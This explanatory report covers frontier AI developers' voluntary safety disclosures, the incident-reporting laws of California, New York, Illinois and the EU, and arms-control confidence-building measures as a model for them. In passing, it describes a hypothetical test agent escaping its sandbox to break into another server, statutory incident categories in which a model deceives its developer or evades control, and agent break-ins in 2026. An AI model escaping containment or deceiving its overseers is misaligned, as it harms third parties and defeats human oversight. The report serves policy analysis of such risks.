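# Voluntary disclosure of safety-relevant information among frontier AI developers

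## What voluntary disclosure covers, who receives it and where the law already requires it

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, make voluntary disclosures when they tell one another, governments or the public about their computing facilities, training runs and safety failures without being legally required to. These disclosures range from published accounts of a new model's risks to confidential warnings between companies' security teams. The companies compete, and much of the information that would let an outsider judge how dangerous a model is would also help a rival build one.

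### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. Legislators needed a threshold that is easier to measure than capability, so they count the arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the first US state law of its kind, applies to anyone who trains, or begins to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

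A training run is one continuous or linked computation that produces a model or substantially changes it. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 29 days on 100,000 chips that each complete 400 trillion operations a second. SB 53 counts later rounds of training on the same model toward the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

The training run produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. During the run, the developer also saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, perhaps every few hours, so that it doesn't lose a month's work if hardware fails. Each checkpoint is also a working model, though usually weaker than the final version.

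A safety incident is an event in which a model, or a failure to secure it, causes harm or breaches set limits. For example, a developer might give an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) a hacking exercise inside a sealed test network. It would be an incident if the agent got out and broke into another company's server, and a near miss if an engineer noticed and closed the gap in the network while the agent was still probing. The near miss harms nobody, but it involves the same flaw in the network.

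### What a developer can tell, and to whom

A developer can disclose facts about its facilities (where its data centres are, how much computing power they hold, who owns them), its training runs (when one starts, how large it will be, what the model is expected to be able to do) and its incidents and near misses. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists eight items that a company could announce before a training run begins, including how many weeks outside testers will have with the model.

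Developers can disclose information to the public, other developers, governments, or a trusted third party that collects confidential information from rivals and passes on only what they have agreed to share. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, acts somewhat like a trusted third party.

What a company should disclose depends on who receives it. For example, Belfield suggests that a company tell the public only whether the security of the computers training its next model is good enough to meet its commitments. It would tell its home government much more, including which level it has reached on the five-level security scale of the research organisation RAND, and what it has done to secure its buildings, staff and networks. Publishing that detail would show thieves where the gaps are, but the government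 can use it to help the company, which may need help to reach the top level because doing so is so hard.

Rival developers are unlikely to break into a data centre, but disclosing information to them carries a legal risk, because competition law can restrict private exchanges of commercially sensitive information between competitors. Belfield suggests limiting the exchange to what is necessary or sending it through a government or a third party. A third party could, for instance, tell all six FMF members that each had reached at least level three, without revealing which had gone higher.

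*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes which information each group should receive. Only governments would receive details of current and upcoming training runs, including the model's design and data. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive risk assessments, reports of incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and descriptions of safeguards. Developers would receive information only if they also contributed it, which would give them a reason to join and prevent free-riding.

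Kolt and colleagues concede that the scheme does not make clear who should receive a better technique for making a model do what its developer intends. Such a technique is a safety measure but also improves the product, so it could belong with the information for rivals or with the information for governments only. This seems to be more than a marginal case, since customers pay for models that follow instructions reliably.

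### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026) distinguishes the three terms in its title by timing, direction, purpose and actors. People often use these terms interchangeably.

Information sharing is continuous. Companies, researchers and governments exchange knowledge before any specific incident so that all of them can learn and prevent harm. Incident reporting starts when an event meets a definition. The company then notifies an authority within a set time, and information normally goes only from the company to the authority because the purpose is oversight. A law or order usually requires the report, though a company can also make one voluntarily. Incident response is the work of containing and repairing the damage in real time. The company's technical,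 legal and security staff lead it and bring in affected parties and outside specialists as needed.

The escaped agent from the earlier example would lead to all three. The engineers respond by shutting it down and calling the owner of the server. The company's lawyers report by sending a notice to a state agency. The security team shares information by telling its counterparts elsewhere which flaw in the test network let the agent out, so that they can check their own networks.

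The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) wants voluntary and compulsory reporting kept separate. Its main argument is that companies will describe fewer near misses to their peers if doing so sets off a legal reporting deadline, or if they fear penalties, lawsuits or lost commercial advantage. The FMF therefore recommends narrow, precise triggers for compulsory reports and leaves most near misses to voluntary channels. Its members have exchanged safety information through such channels under an agreement since March 2025.

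The FMF represents companies that any reporting duty would bind, which gives it a reason to prefer narrow duties. The incentive it describes is still plausible. But under its remedy, a regulator learns about a near miss only if the company that had it chooses to disclose it.

### Learning and reassurance

Developers may want disclosure from each other to learn from failures they have not yet had themselves, and to know that nobody is cutting corners, because a company that suspects its rivals of skimping on tests will feel pressure to skimp too. Kolt and colleagues list both benefits of reporting, which they say builds a habit of admitting mistakes and could deter developers from speeding up at the expense of safety.

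These aims call for different kinds of disclosure. Disclosure for learning should be candid, fast and technically detailed, but the company's name hardly matters, and anonymity may even help. Disclosure for reassurance has to name the company and make statements that outsiders can compare and test. Belfield gives the example of testing whether the length of a training run, the computing power, the amount of data and the expected capability roughly fit together. This test is possible because researchers know approximately how a model's performance grows with the resources used to train it. If a company's four figures do not fit, others have grounds to ask questions.

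The conflict is clearest with near misses. A company that reports ten in a year may be careless, or it may be looking harder than a company that reports two. A rival or regulator who reads the numbers for reassurance will tend to judge the first company less safe, which gives it a reason to report fewer the next year. Removing the companies' names makes reporting safer for them, but anonymous reports cannot reassure anyone about a particular rival.

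### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven US companies made voluntary commitments to the White House to share information on managing AI risks with others in the industry, governments, civil society and academia. In passages that Kolt and colleagues quote, they also promised to report what their systems can and cannot do and which uses are appropriate, and to let outsiders find and report vulnerabilities.

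Sixteen companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. Belfield quotes the two commitments that bear on disclosure. Under Commitment I, the companies assess the risks of each model throughout its life, including "as appropriate, before and during training". Under Commitment VII, they tell the public how they are carrying out the other commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share anything withheld on those grounds with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate".

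That last provision is the useful one because a good reason to withhold information from the public no longer justifies withholding it from everyone. The two commitments are otherwise loose, with no deadline or standard form, and each company judges for itself what is proportionate. They name home governments among the trusted actors but not rival developers, so the 2023 text went further on sharing between companies.

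In the findings that open SB 53, the California Legislature credited the major developers with making it industry practice to publish safety frameworks. It also found that not all of these developers reported consistently or sufficiently, and concluded that reporting had to become mandatory.

### Where the law requires disclosure

New York and Illinois followed California. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act (S. 8828; New York State Senate, 2026) on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315; Illinois General Assembly) became law on 6 July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three state laws as versions of one template, and they share most of their definitions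 word for word. The European Union's AI Act also covers general-purpose models, and its voluntary code of practice sets out in detail how their developers can comply.

| Law | Status | Serious incidents: to whom and how fast | Other disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; signing the code is voluntary | To the EU's AI Office without undue delay; signatories of the code accept deadlines of 2 to 15 days, by severity | To the European Commission, within two weeks: notice that a model has reached or will reach 10²⁵ FLOP. To the AI Office, on request: technical documentation |
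| California Legislature, SB 53 | In force | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery | To the public: a safety framework, and a report on each new model by its release. To the state, in confidence: summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months |
| New York State Senate, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | To a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of a determination or a reasonable belief | As in California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts at least every two years |
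| Illinois General Assembly, SB 315 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | To the state emergency agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours of a reasonable belief | As in California, plus a yearly statement of ownership and a yearly independent audit, which the developer publishes with redactions |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | A bill, not law | Would require developers to report incidents | Would require public information on models, risk plans and review by outside verifiers |

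All three states also require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the enacted text in California, the longer 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, so a developer that notices an intrusion months late can still report it on time. An analysis by the California State Assembly instead counted the 15 days from the incident itself.

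The duty to report is narrower than the word "incident" suggests. The states require reports of "critical safety incidents", and the definition has four branches:

- someone gains access to the weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes to pass, meaning roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime unsupervised or evades control
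- the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or suffers bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk

Under that wording, a spy who copies a frontier model's weights without injuring anyone triggers no report in any of the three states. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a wider definition that includes thefts causing only property damage, but that definition does not govern the developer's duty to report. Near misses are not reportable unless they meet the deception branch. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the incidents leading developers had recently disclosed involved no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths, so few if any would have counted under the catastrophic-risk branch.

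None of these state laws requires a developer to tell another developer anything directly. Incident reports are exempt from the states' public-records laws, and the public will receive only a yearly summary without names, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. A competitor may therefore learn, up to a year late, that an incident occurred at an unnamed developer. The state laws also do not require developers to give advance notice of a training run or describe a data centre, although the confidential summaries of internal use do cover unreleased models.

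The law also covers statements that companies make voluntarily. Under all three acts, a frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A large developer that fails to follow its own safety framework also faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states. These rules give readers more reason to trust a published promise, but they may also lead companies to promise less.

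President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, who held the model weights and the results of adversarial testing, as Kolt and colleagues describe. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The main candidate to replace it is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a floor vote was possible in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill would give outside verifiers 72 hours to refer a model to the Secretary of Commerce if they judge that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

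Developers have proposed federal rules of their own. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would write the three state laws into federal law and bar the states from acting, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Anthropic's draft bill, which Baker Botts described on 5 November as one of several competing proposals, would send reports of major incidents to the Department of Commerce and override some state laws on the subject. One national rule is easier for these companies to comply with than three state ones. The state laws already let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter.

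## How arms control uses information exchange to build confidence

Governments needed to reassure each other long before AI developers did. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each feared a surprise attack and could mistake the other's routine activity for the start of one. From the 1960s, they and their allies agreed on ways to tell each other what they were doing, known as confidence-building measures (CBMs).

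### How a confidence-building measure works

A confidence-building measure (CBM) reduces rivals' uncertainty about each other, usually without limiting the weapons they may own. It can be formal or informal, and a state can adopt one alone, according to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop on applying CBMs to AI.

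Advance notice of a military exercise helps neighbouring countries recognise routine activity and makes unusual activity harder to hide. Suppose a country moves 20,000 soldiers toward its border for training. To the neighbour, the first days of the exercise look much like the first days of an invasion, with trainloads of tanks and heavy radio traffic. If the country announced six weeks earlier which units would come, where they would train and when they would go home, the neighbour can compare the notice with what it sees. If everything matches, it can relax. If the tanks are still there a week after the announced end, it can ask why.

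Notifying a neighbour about a military exercise builds confidence only if the neighbour can see at least part of the exercise. Repeated notices work better, because a country that has sent thirty accurate ones has a reputation for accuracy to lose.

Shoker and colleagues give several reasons why governments accept confidence-building measures more readily than treaties. Fewer parties have to bargain, the measures are often voluntary, and states can start small and develop them into formal rules. States can also change or discard them easily. That helps with a fast-moving technology, but it means a measure may disappear when relations worsen and both sides need it most.

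### The hotline and the rules at sea

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to connect Washington and Moscow directly, and the link opened that August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages are harder to misunderstand and give the reader time to think. Each side wrote in its own language. Both sides encrypted their messages with tapes of random characters, a method they already knew, so neither had to reveal its secret cipher machines.

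The hotline proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and President Johnson sent carrier aircraft toward it. The Soviet Union could have thought the United States was entering the war, so Johnson used the hotline to explain that the planes were only going to investigate. The message concerned one specific act, and the Soviets could check it by watching where the planes went.

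The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships and aircraft followed each other so closely in the 1960s that some of them collided. The agreement required ships watching the other navy to keep a safe distance and use agreed signals. It banned mock attacks on the other side's ships and required notice, normally three to five days ahead, of activities at sea that would endanger shipping. It did not limit the size or weapons of either fleet.

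Officers from the two navies also met every year, mostly in private, to review recent incidents. Dangerous encounters became less common after 1972, though they did not end. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in a dispute over the Americans' right to sail there, which the agreement did not settle. The yearly meeting is probably the closest historical model for developers who want to compare near misses. Officers on both sides had the same job, and they could discuss how a collision nearly happened without first agreeing on who was at fault.

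### Advance notice of military exercises

In the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, thirty-five states, including the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and almost every country in Europe, agreed to announce large military exercises in advance. Over the following decades, they lowered the size at which an exercise had to be announced and added ways to check compliance.

| Agreement | Notice for exercises of | How far ahead | Observers | Inspection |
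|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Final Act (1975) | more than 25,000 troops | 21 days | If the host chooses to invite them | None |
| Stockholm Document (1986) | at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days | Host must invite them from 17,000 troops | Up to three a year in each state, with no right of refusal |
| Vienna Document (first version 1990; thresholds as in the 2011 version) | at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | 42 days | Host must invite them from 13,000 troops | As in Stockholm, plus visits to check the yearly data on forces |

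The Helsinki rules were weak. On Soviet territory they covered only a strip 250 kilometres wide along the border, and no state could insist on observing an exercise. In September 1981, during the crisis in Poland, the Soviet Union held a very large exercise and left the number of troops out of its notice.

The Stockholm Document added a right of inspection. A state that doubted another's notice of a military exercise could demand an inspection, and its inspectors had to be allowed into the country within 36 hours of the request. American officers used this right to inspect a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987. The Vienna Document added a yearly exchange of data on forces, major weapons and military budgets, which gave states a baseline for judging each exercise.

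Governments soon found gaps in the Vienna Document's rules. In 2017, Russia and Belarus said their joint exercise involved about 12,700 troops, just under the level at which they would have had to invite observers. Western governments estimated several times that number. The document also exempts exercises held without warning to the troops involved, and Russia held many of these from 2013 on.

In February 2022, with Russian forces massed on its border, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to demand an explanation. Russia gave none and invaded within two weeks. The Vienna Document did not prevent a war that one side had chosen, but the refusal was still informative, because a government with an innocent explanation would have had good reason to offer it.

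### The yearly forms on biology

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a closer parallel to AI, because the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons and satellite pictures will not show which. States may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, and they must destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes (United Nations, 2025). The convention has no inspectors. Shearer, Potter and colleagues explain in *BWC confidence building measures* that its members created these measures because they had no verification regime, although Shoker and colleagues count the convention among treaties with third-party verification.

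The members agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year, and experts designed the forms in 1987. The official titles of the current forms appear in the United Nations' *How to submit*. Each return covers the previous calendar year:

- Form A covers research centres and laboratories, and national biological defence programmes.
- Form B covers outbreaks of infectious disease and similar events that toxins cause.
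- Form C covers the publication of research results.
- Form E covers laws and regulations.
- Form F covers past offensive and defensive research programmes.
- Form G covers vaccine production facilities.

According to UNODA's *Confidence Building Measures*, members deleted a seventh form, D, in 2011. The questions on the remaining forms are fairly concrete. On the United Nations form for laboratories, for instance, a government gives the number and floor area of its maximum-containment units, which handle the most dangerous organisms, and reports whether the defence ministry pays for the work. Form B covers unusual outbreaks, because one near a military laboratory may be the first sign of a leak.

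Participation has grown but remains far from complete. According to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), 106 states filed in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, about 60% of what are now 189 members. In a United Nations (2025) transcript, the head of the UN unit that handles the forms told a working group in August 2025 that 35 states had never filed, down from 62 in 2020, and that only 67 had met that year's April deadline. The official added that about 65% of the 2025 returns were open only to other governments.

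Few officials read the returns that other states send, so wider participation alone can't build confidence. At a workshop in late 2024, the unit surveyed about 60 of the national officials responsible for the convention. Only 7% said they regularly looked at other countries' returns, while 59% said they rarely or never did. The sample was small and not random, but these officials are the people most likely to read the returns.

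The UN official also said that many of the people who fill in the forms have no legal power to demand information from other ministries or from laboratories. An AI company's policy team might have the same trouble with its own engineers. According to CBW Events, though, collecting the data has the benefit of forcing ministries that rarely talk to each other to find out what their country is doing.

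The Soviet case showed how little the forms could prove. The Soviet Union filed returns from the first year, 1987, while running the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it hidden in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax had escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director who defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Russia finally admitted on Form F that there had been an offensive programme.

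The UN unit therefore tells governments not to use the forms to judge whether others comply. The forms are still modestly useful because an honest state can use them to prevent needless suspicion of a new laboratory. A dishonest state also has to put its claims in writing, and a defector or a later government may contradict them.

### Open Skies

The Treaty on Open Skies let states observe each other from the air instead of relying on each other's written reports. President Eisenhower proposed mutual surveillance flights in 1955, but the Soviet Union rejected them as spying. The idea returned after the Cold War. States signed the treaty in 1992, and it took effect in 2002.

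The Open Skies Treaty, which eventually had 34 members, let each member make a fixed number of unarmed observation flights a year over the others' territory at 72 hours' notice. Officials from the observed country were on board, and the agreed cameras could show a tank but not much detail of one. Any member could obtain the pictures, which was the most useful part for small states because they had no spy satellites. The limit on image quality also helped the observed country, because others could count its tanks without learning how they were built.

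Members of the Open Skies Treaty flew more than 1,500 observation missions over one another's territory. The United States left in November 2020 after accusing Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and Russia left in December 2021. The treaty had good technical checks, but each government stayed only as long as it thought the treaty served its interests.

### When information can change behaviour

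Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, helps explain why information exchange worked in some of these cases and failed in others. In a simple example, two AI developers must each choose between caution (finishing their safety tests) and racing (cutting the tests short to release first). The table shows one developer's payoffs in arbitrary units. The other developer faces the same choices and payoffs.

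| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company is cautious | 4 | 0 |
| The company races | 3 | 2 |

Both companies do best if both are cautious, because they share a healthy market and avoid a disaster. But a cautious company whose rival races loses its customers and still bears the risk. Each company should therefore do what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt.

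Let *p* be the probability that the rival is cautious. Caution then pays 4*p* on average, and racing pays 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Caution is at least as good when

4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, so *p* ≥ 2/3.

If a company thinks its rival is as likely to race as to be cautious, racing is the better choice, with an average payoff of 2.5 compared with 2 for caution, even though the company would prefer both to be cautious. If a disclosure raises its estimate that the rival will be cautious from 50% to 70%, caution becomes the better choice, although neither the technology nor the market has changed. How much a declaration can raise that estimate depends heavily on whether anyone has checked the declaration.

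Trust also has to be mutual. A company might be almost sure that its rival would like to be cautious and still race, because it suspects that the rival doesn't trust it. This is a good argument for exchanges in which both companies disclose at the same time and each knows that the other has received its information.

The requirement becomes much stricter with more companies. Suppose a developer has five rivals, as each FMF member does within that body, and a single racer would spoil the result for everyone. The developer needs a two-thirds chance that all five rivals are cautious. If their choices are independent, each must be about 92% likely to be cautious, because 0.92 to the fifth power is roughly two-thirds.

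Now suppose that racing against a cautious rival is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, because 5 beats 4 if the rival is cautious and 2 beats 0 if the rival races. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust can't solve it, because a company would race even if it were certain that its rival would be cautious.

Information can still help in that case if it arrives early enough for the rival to react. Suppose the cautious company learns halfway through that its rival is racing, and starts racing too. The racer gets 5 for half the time and 2 for the other half, an average of 3.5, which is less than the 4 it would have had from shared caution. The initially cautious company averages 1 instead of 0. With these payoffs, caution is again the better choice once *p* reaches 2/3.

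The 42 days' notice of a military exercise gave the neighbour time to respond, as well as expressing good intentions. An equivalent notice between developers would have to come before a racing developer had gained most of its advantage. With these numbers, that developer still benefits from racing if nobody notices for more than two-thirds of the period.

### Which game AI developers are in

Observers disagree about which of these games describes AI, mainly because they disagree about how much a lead is worth and who suffers if a model goes wrong.

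Pessimists see the first very powerful model as a prize that the winner keeps. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models such a contest, in which teams can skimp on safety to finish first. The danger rises as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a team that discovers it is just behind can see that a little less safety might let it win. This complicates the case for disclosure, but the result concerns information about teams' progress rather than their precautions. It therefore suggests that developers should be more hesitant to tell rivals about performance than about safety measures.

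Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield took a more hopeful view in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They treat the payoffs as something that companies and governments can change. They list five factors that make cooperation more likely, shown here with the matching values from the example above: more trust between companies (a higher *p*), larger gains from shared caution (the 4), smaller losses from being cautious alone (the 0), smaller gains from racing alone (the 3 or 5), and greater harm to companies if everyone races (the 2). Disclosure mainly affects trust. The other four factors depend more on liability, regulation and what customers will pay for.

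The same disagreement appears between governments. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says the United States has the advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Someone who sees the lead as protection puts a high value on racing alone, and learning more about a rival's caution will not change that.

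Developers probably face different strategic games on different questions. A company gains little from withholding a warning about an attack that then succeeds against a competitor, especially when the public blames the whole industry. Sharing such warnings looks like an assurance game at worst. Cooperating on an extra month of testing before a release is harder, because a company that skips it may permanently win customers from the others.

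### The 2023 workshop

OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held the workshop that Shoker and colleagues report on, and published the proceedings in August 2023. The participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The named authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as well as researchers from several policy institutes. No named author is from Google DeepMind, Meta or a Chinese institution, though some participants stayed anonymous. The authors did not write on behalf of their employers.

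They listed measures that either companies or governments could carry out:

- crisis hotlines
- incident sharing
- model cards, system cards and transparency reports, which describe what a model is for, its limits and how it did in tests
- labels and hidden watermarks that show where a piece of content came from
- joint red teaming, in which people from several organisations try to make a model misbehave
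- table-top exercises, in which officials act out their response to an imagined crisis
- sharing of safety datasets and tests, such as collections of requests that a model should refuse

The proceedings also suggest disclosing procedures instead of facts about models. A government or company could name the people who must approve a worrying capability, or just say which capabilities need extra approval. This reveals almost nothing a rival could use, and readers can later ask whether the named people did approve.

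These measures have limits. System cards often describe a version of the model that isn't available to outsiders, who therefore can't repeat the tests, and a military rival may have reasons to exaggerate or understate its results. Software is also harder to monitor than hardware. The parties that most need table-top exercises distrust each other, which makes the exercises hard to organise.

Participants could not settle what counts as an incident. They suggested separating a dangerous new ability, such as skill at designing a biochemical agent, from large-scale misuse of an ordinary one, such as a spam campaign. They also left open why anyone would join an incident-sharing scheme, and how members could verify reports while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy. Other industries use anonymous data, trusted third parties, confidentiality agreements and audits, but the proceedings do not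 recommend a particular method.

The participants were also unsure who would run such a scheme. It would need money, staff to handle the reports and a third party that everyone trusted. Their ideas ranged from a new office inside a government agency to an international institution, which could reward members with access to shared data and testing facilities. According to the paper, that reward would mean little to the United States or China because both already have plenty of data.

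State laws have since defined what counts as an incident for compulsory reports. Companies still decide what counts in voluntary exchanges, and a narrow legal definition might lead them to withhold anything that falls outside it.

### From states to companies

The workshop was mostly about preventing conflict between states, and companies took part because they build the models. Using CBMs between competing companies extends the idea, and companies differ from states in ways that affect how well they would work.

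No court could punish the Soviet Union for what it left out of its biological returns, but a US developer that makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk can face a civil penalty under the state laws. Its declaration may therefore deserve more initial trust than a government's. Companies can also sign contracts with each other that a court will enforce. But competition law restricts what rival companies may exchange, and it did not apply to two navies discussing collisions. A US penalty also gives little reassurance about a developer that operates only in China.

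Companies also have customers, who provide a check that armies lack. Anyone can pay to use a released model and compare it with the developer's published claims, whereas a foreign government can't pay to test another army's tanks. Customers can't check models that the developer uses only internally. They also give companies a reason to withhold information, because a bank that reads about an escaped AI agent may take its business elsewhere.

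Caution is less risky for companies than for states, because a state that misjudges a neighbour may lose territory or be destroyed, while a company that misjudges a rival loses revenue or, at worst, the business. In the game above, this would raise the payoff for being cautious against a racer. If that payoff were 1 instead of 0, for example, a company would need only 50% confidence that its rival would be cautious, because the expected payoff would be 1 + 3*p* for caution and still 2 + *p* for racing.

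Unlike states, companies have no spy satellites or intelligence services to check what a competitor tells them. States rarely relied on declarations alone, and when they announced a military exercise, they knew the other side was watching anyway. A developer's closest substitutes are public records, released products and what employees say when they change jobs, but a rival can keep an unreleased model hidden from most of these sources. This may be the biggest weakness in the analogy with arms control, and it suggests that companies will need governments or third parties to verify disclosures.

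Shoker and colleagues see one advantage for AI, which is that research on making models safe is partly separate from research on making them more capable, so rivals could share the first and keep the second to themselves. They can often do this, for example with a list of requests that a model should refuse. But the line between safety and capability isn't always clear, as with Kolt and colleagues' example of a technique that makes models follow instructions better.

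### A refused call and a new channel

When a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. Shoker and colleagues report several explanations from researchers. Some thought the Chinese military saw measures like the hotline as a disadvantage and feared they would make bold American behaviour seem normal. Another pointed to incentives within the Chinese system, where officers try to avoid blame for mistakes and don't want to be the one who brings the message to their superiors.

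The hotline's equipment worked. US officials saw a call as a way to calm a crisis, but Chinese officials apparently did not. Shoker and colleagues conclude that a hotline may require both sides to agree on the risks and believe that talking reduces them.

The United States and China announced a new channel for AI on 25 and 26 September 2026, after a summit in Washington. Both statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. The American statement uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese one uses "AI". *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, notes that the White House gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would justify a message or what it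 would contain.

Experts who spoke to VOA had different views on which incidents would trigger a message. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thought an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would have covered some of the agent break-ins of 2026, while Chan's might have produced no messages.

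Triolo also said that both governments would first need rules requiring their AI companies to report serious incidents domestically. The United States has no such federal law. Reports under the state laws go to state agencies and cover only a narrow class of events. For most incidents, the US government could warn China only if a developer had voluntarily told federal officials or the victim had noticed.

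In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the US-China dialogue on AI should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and described the channel as a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

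Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington tightened its restrictions on AI chips for China. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day Bessent presented a different result, an agreement that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. AsiaOne's report of his remarks contains nothing about the incident channel.

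As of late November 2026, the two governments have agreed to have a channel but have not published a threshold for using it or a date for opening it. Their presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The 1963 hotline was first used ten weeks after it was agreed, but its designers only had to connect two capitals. The designers of the new channel also have to decide in advance what counts as a crisis, and they depend on private companies to find out that one has begun.

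## Declaring data centres and computing capacity

Data centres are the easiest thing for a frontier developer to declare, because a large one is almost impossible to hide. Anyone can buy satellite pictures sharp enough to count the fans on a building's cooling units. The largest site that the research organisation Epoch AI tracks is in New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon owns it and Anthropic uses it. Its computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW), more than the city of San Diego uses on average.

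A developer could not hide such a site by leaving it out of a declaration. But the pictures don't show who is renting the computers or what is running on them, so a declaration is most useful on those points.

### What a facility form could contain

A standard form could have one page for each data centre, like the laboratory forms under the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments could check it using satellite and infrared images, readings of power use, customs records, records of large payments, whistleblowers and inspections, all described in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). Researchers and rival companies could use some of these methods too.

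| Entry | Who could check it | What a rival could gain | What a thief could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site: address, buildings, network links to other sites | Anyone with satellite images and building permits, except for the links | Very little | Where the links run |
| Owner of the chips and operator of the building | Anyone with property records and company filings | Names of suppliers | Names of contractors to bribe or impersonate |
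| Tenants, with dates and shares | The chip owner, from its contracts and bills | When a contract ends and capacity comes free | Which building holds a particular developer's models |
| Power, now and planned | Researchers, from images and permits; the grid company, from its meter | When the developer will have room for a larger model | Very little |
| Number and type of chips | The chip maker and customs officials, from sales and shipments; inspectors | The developer's computing costs | Where the most valuable hardware is |
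| Use: training or serving users | Inspectors with access to the developer's records | When a new model may arrive, and how much capacity customers take up | Where to find an unreleased model |
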